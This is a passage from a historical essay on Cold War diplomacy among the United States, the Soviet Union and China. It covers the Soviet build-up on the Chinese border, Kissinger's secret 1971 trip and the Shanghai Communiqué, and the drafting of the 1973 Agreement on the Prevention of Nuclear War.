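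For the later 1970s it is still reasonable to think that the missiles helped, as insurance in case the enemies stopped quarrelling.

### The second Soviet front

The Soviet Union at first relied on border guards to counter China and added army divisions later. By the autumn of 1964, about half of the KGB's 150,000 border guards were near China, while the regular army there had barely changed in two years, according to the CIA's *The Soviet Military Buildup Along the Chinese Border*.

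| Year | Soviet divisions facing China | Rough share of all Soviet divisions | Source for the divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 14 | A tenth | Gerson, from CIA reports |
| 1969 | 27 to 34 | A fifth | Gerson, from CIA reports |
| 1978 | 44 | A quarter | Press report |

The shares are based on Western counts of about 140 divisions in the whole Soviet army in 1965, 150 in 1969 and 170 in 1978. They are rough because many divisions were mostly unmanned until reservists filled them. The 1978 figure comes from *Soviet build-up widens odds against China*, a newspaper report which adds that further divisions were stationed in central Russia and Siberia. Those could have been sent east or west, so whether to count them toward the Chinese front is a judgment call.

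Headquarters are a better sign than divisions of how seriously Moscow took the front, since a government does not need an army staff to run a border police force. In a May 1969 memorandum, *The Soviet Buildup Against China*, CIA analysts counted five or six army or corps headquarters, up from two in 1963. They expected the forces near China to become stronger soon than Soviet forces in Eastern Europe.

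The air and missile forces grew too. Western estimates of Soviet tactical aircraft facing China rise from around 200 in the mid-1960s to over 1,000 ten years later. From the late 1970s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of China from Siberia. NATO counted 441 launchers in 1985, 171 of them in Asia.

Moscow does not appear to have taken these forces from Europe, judging by its spending. The CIA estimated that from 1964 to 1972 the increase in ground and tactical air forces near China was equivalent to about half of the total growth in Soviet spending on such forces. The other half went elsewhere, so both fronts were growing. In 1968 Moscow also added a garrison in Czechoslovakia. The effort against China levelled off from 1972 to 1977, apart from a burst of spending on aircraft in 1975.

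NATO still benefited from the second front. Forty-four more divisions and their aircraft would have made the Soviet army in Germany much more threatening, but from 1969 the Soviet general staff had to consider what China would do if it moved them west. The burden on the Soviet Union was what it could otherwise have bought with the money spent on the second front, which a count of troop withdrawals would not show.

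Estimates of spending are less firm. The CIA's *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* put total Soviet defence spending at 35 to 40 billion roubles in 1967 and 53 to 58 billion in 1977, in constant prices. A broader definition added about 5 billion to each figure. The range for 1977 is 5 billion roubles wide, nearly a tenth of the total. If a tenth of the budget went on China, the whole front would have cost about as much as the CIA's range of uncertainty over total spending.

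Estimates of Soviet defence spending were even less certain. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of defence's share of Soviet output, from 6–8 per cent to 11–13, because it had been underestimating what the Soviet Union paid for weapons the agency already knew about. Division counts are more reliable by comparison, and any single rouble figure for the Chinese front depends on how the forces in reserve were divided up.

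These estimates do look robust on one point, which is that defence took an almost constant share of Soviet output from 1967 to 1977. Economic growth paid for the second front. This was bearable while growth lasted, but the troops still needed food, barracks and new equipment after it slowed. Moscow did not begin to withdraw them in large numbers until the reconciliation with China in the late 1980s.

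China did not need to match the Soviet build-up. Infantry that was already in place, and would have existed anyway, forced a much richer enemy to maintain a modern army at the end of a single long railway.

### American plans: from two and a half wars to one and a half

American planners in the 1960s were supposed to provide for two and a half wars at once: a Soviet attack in Europe, a Chinese attack in Korea or South-East Asia, and a smaller emergency elsewhere, the "half war". In October 1969 Nixon reduced the requirement to one and a half wars, meaning a major attack in either Europe or Asia and a smaller emergency.

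In his February 1970 foreign policy report to Congress, Nixon explained that a coordinated Soviet and Chinese attack was unlikely because it would risk nuclear war and because the two were unlikely to cooperate. He had made the decision before any American official had spoken to a Chinese leader. The United States got this benefit from the Sino-Soviet split alone, without being the pivot or giving anything in return.

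The savings from the change are harder to estimate. The United States had about 3.5 million people in uniform in 1968 and 2.1 million in 1975, but most of that decline came from the end of the war in Vietnam. A fairer baseline is the 2.7 million in uniform in 1964, before the large deployments there, which gives a reduction of somewhat over half a million. Even that is an upper limit on the change's effect, because Congress was also cutting budgets and the end of conscription in 1973 made soldiers more expensive. The army went from 16 divisions before Vietnam to 13 in the early 1970s, then returned to 16 later in the decade by using its existing manpower differently.

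Nixon also admitted that the United States had never had the forces for two and a half wars. Part of the "saving" therefore came from dropping a requirement that Washington had never met. Dropping it still helped, since generals could no longer ask for the divisions needed to meet it.

The new plan's weakness was that it relied on Moscow and Beijing remaining hostile to each other. If they had reconciled, the United States would have needed years to raise the forces it had stopped planning for. The United States and its rivals could all cut forces faster than they could rebuild them, which is a reason not to cut as far as an optimistic assessment allows.

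### China's arsenal now

China kept its nuclear force small long after the triangle ended. In 2013 Wu put it at about 240 warheads and dismissed claims of thousands as baseless. He also wrote that a 1990s forecast that China would move towards a force for fighting limited nuclear wars had proved false. The Belfer Center's *Why China Won't Abandon Its Nuclear Strategy of Assured Retaliation* predicted only a modest expansion.

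They were wrong about the size of China's arsenal. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China had 620 warheads at the start of 2026, more than two and a half times Wu's figure. In 2021 satellite pictures revealed three large fields of missile silos in Gansu, Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia. *China's Nuclear Rise* (Wieninger, 2025) notes that each field could hold scores of intercontinental missiles. Analysts have counted about 300 silos in all. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

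China had about 50 warheads in 1969, when it faced two hostile superpowers, and has expanded its arsenal to 620 while on good terms with Russia. The number of enemies therefore does not explain the growth. Money and technology must account for much of it, and perhaps so does the passing of leaders who thought a handful of warheads was enough.

Analysts disagree about whether China has given up minimum deterrence. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Nuclear Forces* (2021) holds that China is moving beyond it, towards an arsenal equal in quality to the American one. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge did not think the evidence supported that conclusion. She told the same commission that many of the changes seem meant to help the force survive an attack and do not, on their own, signal a departure from the no-first-use pledge (Talmadge 2021).

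The survival arithmetic supports Talmadge up to a point. An attacker that assigns two warheads to each of 300 silos needs 600 for the silos alone, and must hit the empty ones too unless it knows which they are. If it destroys nine in ten, 30 silos are left. But silos cannot be hidden, so China has moved from concealment towards numbers, the first of Wu's four routes. It may also be tempted by the third, firing on warning, which risks a false alarm starting a war.

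American missile defence gives China another reason to build more missiles. In the earlier example, each of 20 missiles had a one-in-ten chance of surviving. If interceptors stop half of those that are launched, each missile's chance of getting through falls to one in twenty, and the chance that at least one does so falls from 88 per cent to 64. China would need 41 missiles to restore the original odds. A government can double its arsenal in this way without expanding its aims, but its rivals will see only that the arsenal has doubled. If the United States then tries to match China and Russia combined, each of them will have a smaller arsenal than the United States.

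In 1978 Deng told Chile's foreign minister that China would stop developing its nuclear weapons once it had the power to counterattack. Six hundred warheads, many of them on mobile missiles, look like enough to counterattack against any defence the United States has today. Growth well past 1,000 would be hard to explain by that need alone, unless American defences had become much better.

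## Opening relations with one enemy because of another, 1969–1972

Hiding its missiles made China harder to disarm but left it with as many enemies. Between 1969 and 1972, Chinese leaders also moved towards an *alignment* with the United States, meaning cooperation against a third power, with or without a treaty. Each government risked the other rejecting its offer in public or using it to bargain with Moscow.

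### The marshals' advice

In February 1969 Mao asked four marshals, Chen Yi, Ye Jianying, Xu Xiangqian and Nie Rongzhen, to study China's position in the world. All four had come under attack in the Cultural Revolution. Mao and Zhou Enlai found the marshals nominal jobs in Beijing factories to keep their rivals from interfering.

In their report of 11 July, which Chen and Wilson translate, the marshals described a struggle among three powers and thought a large war against China unlikely. The Americans had an ocean to cross and had already done badly in Korea and Vietnam. The Soviet Union was the greater threat, but it would have to supply its army over a single railway from Europe while worrying about what the Americans might do in Europe. The marshals wrote that Washington wanted to sit on a mountain and watch two tigers fight. They advised China to prepare for war, send more diplomats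 abroad and go on opposing both superpowers, but did not suggest approaching Washington.

Before the marshals reported again on 17 September, Soviet troops had attacked in Xinjiang, Washington had revealed that Moscow was sounding out reactions to a strike on China, and Kosygin had visited Beijing. The marshals now believed that Soviet leaders wanted a war but had not finally decided on one, and that their decision depended largely on the American attitude. They reasoned that the Americans would not welcome a Soviet victory, which would create an empire with more people and resources than the United States, so even the possibility of an understanding between China and the United States helped to protect China. In July the marshals had counted on the superpowers' quarrel to restrain Moscow without any effort by China, but now they wanted China to exploit it by negotiating with both and resuming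 the ambassadors' talks in Warsaw when the time was right.

Chen Yi added some ideas of his own, which he called "wild". The Warsaw talks had produced nothing in more than ten years, so he thought China should propose a meeting of ministers or even higher officials, without preconditions. He also suggested holding the resumed Warsaw talks in China's own embassy to keep them secret. He still upheld China's claim to Taiwan but thought higher-level talks could settle the issue gradually, whereas China had previously insisted on dealing with Taiwan first.

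The influence of this advice is uncertain, because the published excerpts do not show how Mao responded. A month later he left Beijing because he feared a Soviet attack, so the marshals had not convinced him that Moscow would not dare to launch one. But from December China did much of what Chen had proposed.

### Messages that took weeks

The United States had no embassy in Beijing, so Nixon and Kissinger tried several routes at once to reach the Chinese government. Pakistan and Romania were on good terms with both governments, and their presidents could pass on messages that few American officials would see. Most of the later dates in the table come from *Negotiating U.S.-Chinese Rapprochement* (Burr 2002), a collection of declassified documents.

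| Message | Route | Sent | Arrived | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon wants better relations | Romania | 3 August 1969 | 7 September 1969 | 35 |
| American destroyers are leaving the Taiwan Strait | Pakistan | 10 October 1969 | About 14 November 1969 | 35 |
| Nixon answers Zhou's offer to receive an envoy | Pakistan | 16 December 1970 | 5 January 1971 | 20 |
| Zhou offers to receive an envoy or Nixon himself | Pakistan | 21 April 1971 | 27 April 1971 | 6 |
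| Zhou agrees to a visit by Kissinger | Pakistan | 29 May 1971 | 31 May 1971 (summary) | 2 |

The couriers got faster, but the longest delay was in Zhou's reply to Nixon's message of December 1970. The message was in Beijing by 5 January, and Zhou did not answer it for 106 days. In that time South Vietnamese troops, with American air support, invaded Laos. Zhou later told Kissinger that this invasion and the American invasion of Cambodia in 1970 had interrupted the contacts. During the wait, Kissinger could not tell whether the reply was late or the silence was a refusal. On 27 April he was about to try again through Jean Sainteny, a French friend with contacts in the Chinese embassy in Paris, when the Pakistani ambassador, Agha Hilaly, brought Zhou's answer.

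Go-betweens could also misjudge what a president wanted. On 1 August 1969, Nixon told Pakistan's president, Yahya Khan, that he would welcome an accommodation with China. Four weeks later, Kissinger's staff explained to Ambassador Hilaly that Nixon had meant for Yahya to mention this in a low-key way, at some natural moment. By then, Yahya had apparently passed the message on.

The official route worked little better. In September 1969 Nixon told Walter Stoessel, his ambassador in Warsaw, to speak to the senior Chinese diplomat there. Stoessel made contact on 3 December, when he cornered a Chinese interpreter at a Yugoslav reception. The ambassadors' talks resumed on 20 January 1970 but lapsed after American troops entered Cambodia that spring.

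### Signals that either side could take back

While they waited for messages, the two governments made small gestures they could reverse if nothing came of them. In July 1969 Washington let scholars, journalists and a few other groups travel to China, and allowed American tourists to bring home $100 worth of Chinese goods.

In early October Marshall Green, the State Department's senior official for East Asia, suggested withdrawing the destroyers that had patrolled the Taiwan Strait since 1950. Kissinger presented the withdrawal to Hilaly as a concession, although the administration was ending the patrol anyway to save money. The withdrawal was therefore poor evidence of goodwill, but Beijing did not know the reason for it.

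In December China freed two Americans whose yacht had strayed into its waters that February. According to Burr, Hilaly told Kissinger on 19 December that the release was a direct response to the news about the destroyers. That was only partly true, because the Chinese Foreign Ministry had advised Mao to release the two on 7 November, a week before Kissinger's message reached Zhou. The ministry was responding to a routine inquiry about them made on 27 October by the American consul general in Hong Kong, which it took for a test of China's attitude. Mao approved the release on 4 December, after Kissinger's message had arrived. Each government was so alert for signals that it mistook the other's routine business for one, though this time the mistake did no harm.

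In April 1971 China invited an American table tennis team. Nixon announced on April 14 that he would speed up visas for Chinese visitors and relax controls on using dollars in trade with China. Zhou's invitation was dated a week later.

### Kissinger's secret visit, July 1971

Zhou's message of 21 April, quoted by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, offered to receive an American envoy "publicly", but Nixon asked for a secret meeting first. In July Kissinger went to Pakistan, where he was to feign illness and retire to the hills to recover. One of his aides recalls in ChinaFile's *The First American Official to Visit China since 1949* that Kissinger had already caught a real stomach complaint in India and had to hide it until the feigned illness was due to begin. He flew to Beijing on 9 July.

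Kissinger spent seventeen hours there with Zhou. The table sets out what Zhou asked for on Taiwan and what Kissinger answered. It draws on the transcript of their first meeting (the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*) and Kissinger's report to Nixon five days later.

| Zhou's request | Kissinger's answer |
|---|---|
| Withdraw all American forces from Taiwan | Two-thirds would leave after the war in Indochina, and the rest as relations improved |
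| Recognise the People's Republic as China's only government | Impossible within eighteen months, but likely early in Nixon's second term |
| Treat the 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan as invalid | No commitment |
| Support neither "two Chinas" nor Taiwanese independence | Agreed |
| Keep Japanese troops from replacing American ones | Agreed |

Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that he and Zhou had mentioned Taiwan only briefly at their first session, but Burr counted about nine pages on it in the 46-page transcript. Zhou first spoke hopefully of diplomatic relations after Kissinger had ruled out a "two Chinas" policy, so the discussion of Taiwan made progress possible.

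The Americans wanted a presidential visit, help in ending the Vietnam War and a secure way to communicate. In *My Talks with Chou En-lai*, Kissinger told Nixon that he had deliberately linked the issue of the troops on Taiwan to the war, and that Zhou had not objected. Zhou promised to talk to the North Vietnamese but did not offer to pressure them, and he revealed that they had not told him about their recent secret talks with Kissinger in Paris. Zhou ignored a proposal for a hot line, and the two men agreed to communicate through the Chinese embassy in Paris instead.

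Kissinger also promised that the United States would never collude with others against China and would consult it before taking any major step that affected its interests. Zhou showed his worry about Moscow when they discussed dates for Nixon's visit. He suggested the summer of 1972 and preferred that Nixon meet the Soviet leaders first, explaining that China was afraid of nobody but did not want unnecessary trouble. Kissinger would not promise that Nixon would go to Moscow first, and said that a summer visit to China would look like electioneering. Zhou then moved the visit to the spring, and Nixon announced it on 15 July 1971.

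Zhou immediately saw a weakness in the promises on Taiwan, remarking that Nixon's time in office was limited. Kissinger admitted that the troop withdrawals were Nixon's personal decisions and that neither Congress nor the bureaucracy knew of them. The promised recognition early in a second term depended on Nixon winning reelection and staying in office. He won, but resigned in August 1974 without fulfilling the promise.

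### What Nixon told Zhou in February 1972

Nixon met Mao for an hour on 21 February. The next afternoon he gave Zhou five assurances on Taiwan, which appear in the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between Richard Nixon and Zhou Enlai*:

- There was one China, and Taiwan was part of it.
- The United States would not support Taiwanese independence.
- It would discourage Japan from moving in as American troops left.
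- It would support any peaceful settlement, and no Nationalist attack on the mainland.
- It would work towards normal relations with Beijing.

Nixon explained that the problem was less carrying out this policy than "what we are going to say about it". He said that if the joint statement went too far, the American right, which backed Taiwan, would join friends of the Soviet Union, India and Japan in attacking the whole opening to China. Both presidential candidates might then have to make promises to Taiwan. He was asking Zhou to accept weak public wording in return for stronger private assurances, which left Zhou with no public record of those assurances to cite if a later president disowned them.

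Nixon told Zhou that the Soviet Union had more forces on the Chinese border than facing the Western alliance. This could be true only if the forces facing the West included the roughly 30 Soviet divisions in Eastern Europe but not those in the western Soviet Union. By most Western estimates, no more than a quarter of the Soviet army faced China. Nixon had a reason to exaggerate because he was arguing that American military strength also protected China.

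Kissinger was more exact when he briefed Ye Jianying, one of the four marshals of 1969, on 23 February. He described the Soviet divisions, aircraft and missiles near China, including the explosive power of some of the nuclear warheads. Burr recounts in *Nixon's Trip to China* (2003) that Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, had offered such information in January without asking for anything in return. Kissinger told Ye that even the intelligence officers who had prepared the figures did not know he was passing them on. Ye called the briefing very useful and took it as a sign that Washington wanted better relations.

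That day Nixon also told Zhou that the United States would oppose any Soviet aggression against China. Burr points out that nobody had worked out how. Kissinger's staff once studied the question and came up with only a United Nations resolution. The briefing was more useful to China than the pledge, because the Chinese army could use the figures whatever the United States did in a crisis.

### A communiqué that recorded disagreement

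Kissinger brought a conventional draft of the joint statement to Beijing in October 1971, with blanks for the dates of the visit and the length of Nixon's talks with Mao. Zhou thought a show of harmony would convince nobody and proposed that each side set out its own views.

The two governments issued a joint communiqué in Shanghai at the end of Nixon's visit. In the copy held by the University of Maryland, China praises revolution and resistance to oppression, while the United States speaks of individual freedom in a separate passage. Stating these differences openly let China show North Vietnam and North Korea that it had not abandoned them, and let Nixon show the same to South Korea and Japan.

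The wording on Taiwan needed more care. Kissinger and the deputy foreign minister, Qiao Guanhua, were still working on it after midnight on 26 February. They settled on a sentence in which the United States "acknowledges" that all Chinese on both sides of the strait consider Taiwan part of one China, and does not challenge that position. This wording recognised the Chinese view without agreeing with it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What is the Secret Agreement between the United States and China* contrasts it with Nixon's plain statement to Zhou five days earlier that Taiwan is part of China. The Richard Nixon Foundation's *The Opening of China* says the United States affirmed that Taiwan is part of China, but Nixon did so only in private.

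In the communiqué, the United States also called full withdrawal of its forces from Taiwan its "ultimate objective" and promised to reduce them in the meantime as tension in the area eased. "The area" could mean the Taiwan Strait or Vietnam, so the phrase gave Beijing a reason to want the war there to end.

The two governments agreed that neither should seek "hegemony", or domination over other states, in Asia and the Pacific, and that both opposed any other country's attempt to do so. They did not name the Soviet Union, but it fitted the description best, though Chinese leaders also had Japan in mind. The clause required neither government to do anything. In the same document, they denied making any agreement directed at other states. Four days earlier, Kissinger had read out the positions of Soviet missiles to a Chinese marshal.

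### What secrecy cost

Nixon wanted secrecy because the State Department, he told Zhou, "leaks like a sieve", and because he expected opponents to attack the policy before it had produced anything. Secrecy would also prevent embarrassment if the mission failed. These were good reasons to hide the July trip until Kissinger had an agreement, but they don't explain why Washington kept its allies uninformed after that.

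Kissinger left Beijing on 11 July, and Nixon made the announcement on the 15th. Telling Tokyo privately in those four days could no longer have prevented the meeting, though a leak would have spoiled the surprise. Japan's prime minister, Sato Eisaku, got only minutes of warning. His government had refused to recognise Beijing, largely out of loyalty to the United States, and the two allies had agreed to coordinate any change in China policy. The National Security Archive counts the announcement, along with the import surcharge and dollar measures that followed in August, among the "Nixon shocks" that soured relations for years.

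Sato's successor, Tanaka Kakuei, went to Beijing in September 1972 and opened diplomatic relations, more than six years before the United States did. Nixon had promised Zhou to restrain Japan over Taiwan, but his treatment of the Japanese government had given it less reason to follow his lead.

Taiwan lost more. Kissinger was in Beijing again on 25 October 1971, when the United Nations voted to give China's seat to the People's Republic. American diplomats had to ask for votes to keep a place for Taiwan while the president's adviser was visiting the rival government. One cannot prove that the visit changed the result, since support for Beijing had been growing for years. Taiwan's defence treaty with the United States remained in force, but Taipei had no part in the talks about its future, and its ambassador had to ask the White House for an explanation after Nixon returned from China.

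Nixon and Kissinger shut out the American officials best placed to catch mistakes. Secretary of State Rogers did not attend the meeting with Mao and held separate talks with the Chinese foreign minister on trade and exchanges. Marshall Green, who had suggested withdrawing the destroyers, saw the communiqué only when it was nearly finished. By his later account, he noticed that it reaffirmed American defence commitments to other Asian allies but not the one to Taiwan. Readers could have concluded that the United States had dropped its defence treaty with Taiwan. The negotiators hurriedly reworded the passage, and Kissinger reaffirmed the commitment orally in Shanghai.

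### How Moscow reacted

Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, saw the danger early. The National Security Archive quotes him on the prospect that Washington and Beijing would use their relationship "to exert pressure on us". Events then moved quickly:

- **15 July 1971:** Nixon announces that he will visit China.
- **10 August:** Moscow formally invites him to visit the Soviet Union.
- **3 September:** The four powers occupying Berlin sign an agreement on the city.
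- **12 October:** Washington and Moscow announce a summit for May 1972.
- **21–28 February 1972:** Nixon is in China.
- **22–30 May:** Nixon is in Moscow, where he and Brezhnev sign the first SALT agreements.

At most, the dates support the claim that Kissinger's July trip to China hurried Moscow into fixing a date for a summit it already wanted. Kissinger told Zhou in July that a Soviet summit had already been agreed in principle. The October announcement of the summit, which opens *Soviet Union, October 1971–May 1972*, a volume of American documents, referred to exchanges over the past year and to progress in other negotiations. The Berlin and arms talks had also been under way since before Kissinger's trip. Proving that the trip hurried Moscow would require a record of Soviet leaders giving China as their reason. Dobrynin's remark shows that he made the connection, but it doesn't show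 that the Politburo acted on it.

The briefings did not stay secret for long. On 9 March 1972 Dobrynin told Kissinger that Moscow had heard from Chinese sources that Kissinger had given Beijing information about Soviet forces on the border. Dobrynin dated this to October, not February, so his information may have been poor, or he may have been trying to get Kissinger to confirm a suspicion. Kissinger reported the conversation to Huang Hua, China's ambassador to the United Nations. Moscow did not cancel the summit over the briefings.

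A harder test came on 8 May, when Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours two weeks before he was due in Moscow. Brezhnev still received him. He may have feared that refusing would leave Beijing as the only summit of the year. He also had an arms agreement almost ready to sign, hopes of American trade, and treaties on Germany's post-war borders awaiting a vote in the West German parliament on 17 May. Any of these could have been enough reason to proceed.

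## Answering an offer to combine against the third power, 1970–1973

From 1970, while Washington was looking for a way to reach Beijing, Soviet officials tried to enlist the United States against China. Kennedy had made a similar approach to Khrushchev about China's nuclear programme in 1963, without success. A flat refusal would have put at risk the arms talks and anything else Nixon wanted from Moscow. But even discussing the offers was bound to alarm Chinese leaders, who were not present and already believed that the superpowers had colluded over the test-ban treaty.

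### "Provocative" attacks, 1970

At the arms talks in Vienna in late April 1970, the chief Soviet delegate, Vladimir Semenov, called for measures to prevent accidental and unauthorised missile launches and to reduce the risk of war through "provocative attack by a third party". His American counterpart, Gerard Smith, told Nixon in *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (1970) that the Americans would present their views on the question the following week. Semenov's only concrete example was a limit on where missile submarines could patrol, which had little to do with China.

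The fear was reasonable, since a country with a few missiles might fire one at Moscow and leave Soviet leaders to blame the Americans. But "provocative" could be read broadly, and Nixon had no doubt that it meant China. In June Kissinger reported that Moscow would accept an agreement limiting missile defences to those needed against third countries. According to the Office of the Historian's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*, Nixon underlined the sentence and wrote "very significant! China" beside it.

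In early July Semenov handed Smith a paper at a concert. By Kissinger's later account, it proposed that the two governments jointly act to stop a provocative attack if they learned of it in time, or punish the attacker if they did not. On 9 July Kissinger told Dobrynin that this seemed almost to suggest an alliance. According to the State Department record, Dobrynin replied that the delegation had drafted the paper, that he had had doubts about it, and that Moscow would drop the clause if Washington disliked it. He also said that an agreement on provocative attack was the major political fact for the Soviet Union, which suggests that Moscow may not have been ready to drop the idea.

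The official Soviet note of those weeks, printed in *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XII*, mentions only "accidental or unsanctioned use". Moscow had put its boldest proposal in a paper it could disown. The summer before, it had similarly left Davydov to ask over lunch about a strike on China.

Kissinger split the proposal in two. He said the technical part, how to notify each other of an accident, should cause no undue problem, but the political part was too important for the arms talks and belonged at a higher level. That gave him a reason to press for a summit that year. The agreement the two governments signed in September 1971 covered accidental and unauthorised launches but included no joint action against anyone.

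### A pledge with two victims

On 12 May 1972, ten days before Nixon arrived in Moscow, Soviet officials made an offer that was harder to decline, in the form of a note and a draft treaty. Both are listed in the Digital National Security Archive's *Soviet Proposal for Treaty on Nuclear Weapons* (1972). The first article of a later version bound the two countries "not to use nuclear weapons against each other".

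The proposal was hard to refuse, because a president who did would seem to be reserving the right to start a nuclear war. When Kissinger hesitated that October, Dobrynin asked him, "Do you intend to use it?"

The problem was what the pledge left out. In July Kissinger had asked Dobrynin how it would apply to three cases, and Moscow replied on 7 September in *Message From the Soviet Leadership to President Nixon*, published by the Office of the Historian.

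| Case | Soviet answer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| One superpower attacks the other's ally with conventional weapons | The other may use nuclear weapons to defend its ally, but both must "localize" their use | Nuclear war in Germany, with Soviet and American territory spared |
| War involving a state with no treaty of protection, for example in the Middle East | No nuclear weapons against each other | Washington could threaten Moscow only with conventional force |
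| A change that upsets the world balance, such as Soviet troops entering India | No nuclear weapons against each other | The same |

China had no defense treaty with the United States, so the draft treated it like the Middle East and India. If the Soviet Union had used nuclear weapons on China, the United States would already have promised not to use them on the Soviet Union in response. Nixon had never promised to defend China with nuclear weapons, but Moscow could not be certain that he wouldn't, and Kissinger came to believe that this uncertainty had helped prevent an attack in 1969. The pledge would have removed the uncertainty and given Washington nothing in return.

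The NATO allies would have lost more, because the United States had promised to defend them. The Soviet army was larger than theirs, and NATO relied on the threat to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing, including against the Soviet Union. If Soviet territory had been exempt, a Soviet government considering an invasion would have had much less to fear, and West Germans could have expected both sides' nuclear weapons to land on them.

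In the note, Moscow also raised the possibility of an American ally, perhaps one with its own nuclear weapons, attacking a Soviet ally. Moscow assumed it would respond against the attacker and asked only what would then happen between the Soviet Union and the United States. This implied that a Soviet strike on Britain or France need not bring the United States into the conflict.

### Brimelow's repair work

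Kissinger told the Chinese about the proposal on 16 May, four days after receiving the draft. According to the State Department record, he told Huang Hua that Washington could not consider an agreement "that implies the right to use nuclear weapons against other countries". He said any text would have to apply to every country, and he thought the problem was probably insoluble.

That summer Kissinger asked for British help. Thomas Brimelow, a senior Foreign Office official who had spent much of his career on the Soviet Union, came to Washington in August and worked on the drafts until the following spring. Kissinger kept the State Department out of it. Lord Cromer, the British ambassador, remarked on how strange it was for the world's most powerful country to ask a foreign government to do its drafting while excluding its own foreign ministry.

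The drafters kept the Soviet idea but turned the promise into a goal that depended on conditions. Nuclear weapons would become unnecessary if neither superpower used or threatened *any* force against the other, the other's allies or third countries. If Soviet tanks crossed into West Germany or China, the conditions would not be met, and the United States would be no more restricted than before.

On 2 October 1972, Kissinger gave Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, an American draft along these lines. Its first article committed the two governments only to "work toward" binding obligations. According to the State Department record, Gromyko complained that "there is no obligation," called the draft weaker than the declaration of principles that Nixon and Brezhnev had signed in May, and said it was tantamount to justifying the use of nuclear weapons. Kissinger agreed to look again at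 accepting the Soviet first article and putting the qualifications elsewhere, and promised an answer in November, after the American election.

At the same lunch, Kissinger joked that Moscow's "allies in Asia" would dislike the proposal and said he had not asked their opinion. Gromyko said that nobody knew about it. "Except the English," Kissinger replied, and he admitted that he had also mentioned it vaguely to the West German negotiator Egon Bahr. Kissinger had briefed Huang Hua, China's UN ambassador, on the proposal nearly five months earlier.

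Soviet negotiators kept pressing for the agreement. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Kissinger's first session with Brezhnev, on 5 May 1973 at the Politburo's hunting lodge in Zavidovo, was mostly about it. Ten days later Kissinger met Chinese diplomats secretly in the White House and gave them the latest draft with American comments. He told them he had already shown them every earlier draft.

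### The agreement, article by article

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War in Washington on 22 June 1973. The table compares the main Soviet articles of September 1972 with the signed text, which appears in the United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of nuclear war* (1974).

| Final article | Soviet draft | Signed text |
|---|---|---|
| I | The two will not use nuclear weapons against each other | Removing the danger of nuclear war is "an objective of their policies"; they will act so as to exclude nuclear war between themselves and between either of them and other countries |
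| II | No equivalent | They proceed "from the premise" that each will refrain from force or threats against the other, its allies and other countries, where these may endanger peace |
| III | They will build their relations with each other to fit the non-use pledge | They will develop relations with each other and with other countries to fit the agreement |
| IV | They will prevent third states from drawing them into a nuclear collision, and try to stop other states' wars from turning nuclear | If a risk of nuclear war appears anywhere, they will consult urgently and try to avert it |
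| V | No equivalent | Each may tell the United Nations, allies and other governments about the consultations |
| VI | The treaty does not affect obligations to other states, the UN Charter or self-defence | The same, with obligations to allies or others in treaties, agreements "and other appropriate documents" |
| VII and VIII | Not among the three main articles | The agreement has no time limit and takes effect on signature |

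Article I no longer contained a pledge not to use nuclear weapons. It also covered war with "other countries", so the Soviet Union could not claim that an attack on China lay outside the agreement. Article II supplied the condition, but left room for dispute over the meaning of "premise" and over which uses of force endanger peace. That vagueness suited Washington, which wanted to avoid a binding promise.

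Article IV was the awkward one for China because it obliged Moscow and Washington to consult each other in a Sino-Soviet nuclear crisis, while neither had any duty to talk to Beijing. But the article no longer included the Soviet wording about third states as the source of trouble, and Article V let the Americans tell the Chinese what was going on, as they were already doing.

Kissinger was especially pleased with the last clause of Article VI. Soviet negotiators wanted it to protect only treaties and formal agreements. The United States had neither with China, so Kissinger insisted on wording that would cover letters and communiqués, such as the Shanghai Communiqué.

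According to the State Department record of 15 May, he gave the Chinese three reasons for signing the agreement with Moscow. First, it would gain time. Second, if Moscow attacked, it would have to go straight from relaxed relations to war, so nobody could confuse the issue. Third, a Soviet attack without consultation would break an obligation to the United States, giving Washington a legal basis to act on behalf of countries that were not its allies.

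The legal argument is the weakest, because the agreement has no penalties and Washington still had no plan for defending China. The agreement did give Nixon an argument in October 1973, when Brezhnev proposed sending Soviet and American troops to Egypt during the Arab-Israeli war and hinted that he might send his own alone. Nixon replied that unilateral action would violate Article II. But American forces also went on worldwide alert that night, and Egypt dropped its request for superpower troops, so it is hard to credit the article with stopping Brezhnev.

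### What Brezhnev wanted it for

Brezhnev made his purpose fairly plain during the drafting. He took Kissinger hunting at Zavidovo and told him over a picnic, with only an interpreter present, that the two superpowers had a joint duty to keep China from becoming a big nuclear power. He asked whether Washington considered China an ally, and Kissinger said it was a friend. Brezhnev replied that the Americans could have any friends they liked, "but you and we should be partners". Kissinger said that his government did not recognise any such duty regarding China.

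On Kissinger's last day, Dobrynin checked that he had taken the conversation seriously and asked whether Washington and Beijing had a formal agreement. Kissinger said there was none, but there were "appropriate instruments", a phrase he borrowed from the draft they were negotiating.

Brezhnev raised the subject of China with Nixon on 23 June, the day after the signing, at Nixon's house in San Clemente, California. In his memoirs Nixon recalled guessing that China would need twenty years to build a force it could risk using against the Soviet Union. Brezhnev held up ten fingers and said that in ten years the Chinese would have weapons equal to what the Soviet Union had then. (Twelve years later China's arsenal was still far smaller than the Soviet one had been in 1969.) By Kissinger's account, Gromyko added that a military arrangement between the United States and China would lead to war.

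These warnings make it hard to believe that the non-use pledge was only about Soviet-American peace, but they do not prove that Brezhnev planned to attack China. He may have wanted American neutrality as insurance, or only wanted Beijing to believe he had it.

### How Beijing and the allies took it

Chinese leaders had seen the drafts and Kissinger's explanations but were not fully reassured. A Foreign Ministry bulletin written just after the summit concluded that the superpowers were moving closer to dominating the world together. Zhou praised the bulletin, but Mao held that the superpowers' rivalry was deeper than their collusion, and in July he attacked the ministry so sharply that Zhou had to criticise himself. China exploded a hydrogen bomb five days after the signing, but such a test takes longer than that to prepare, so it was hardly a response.

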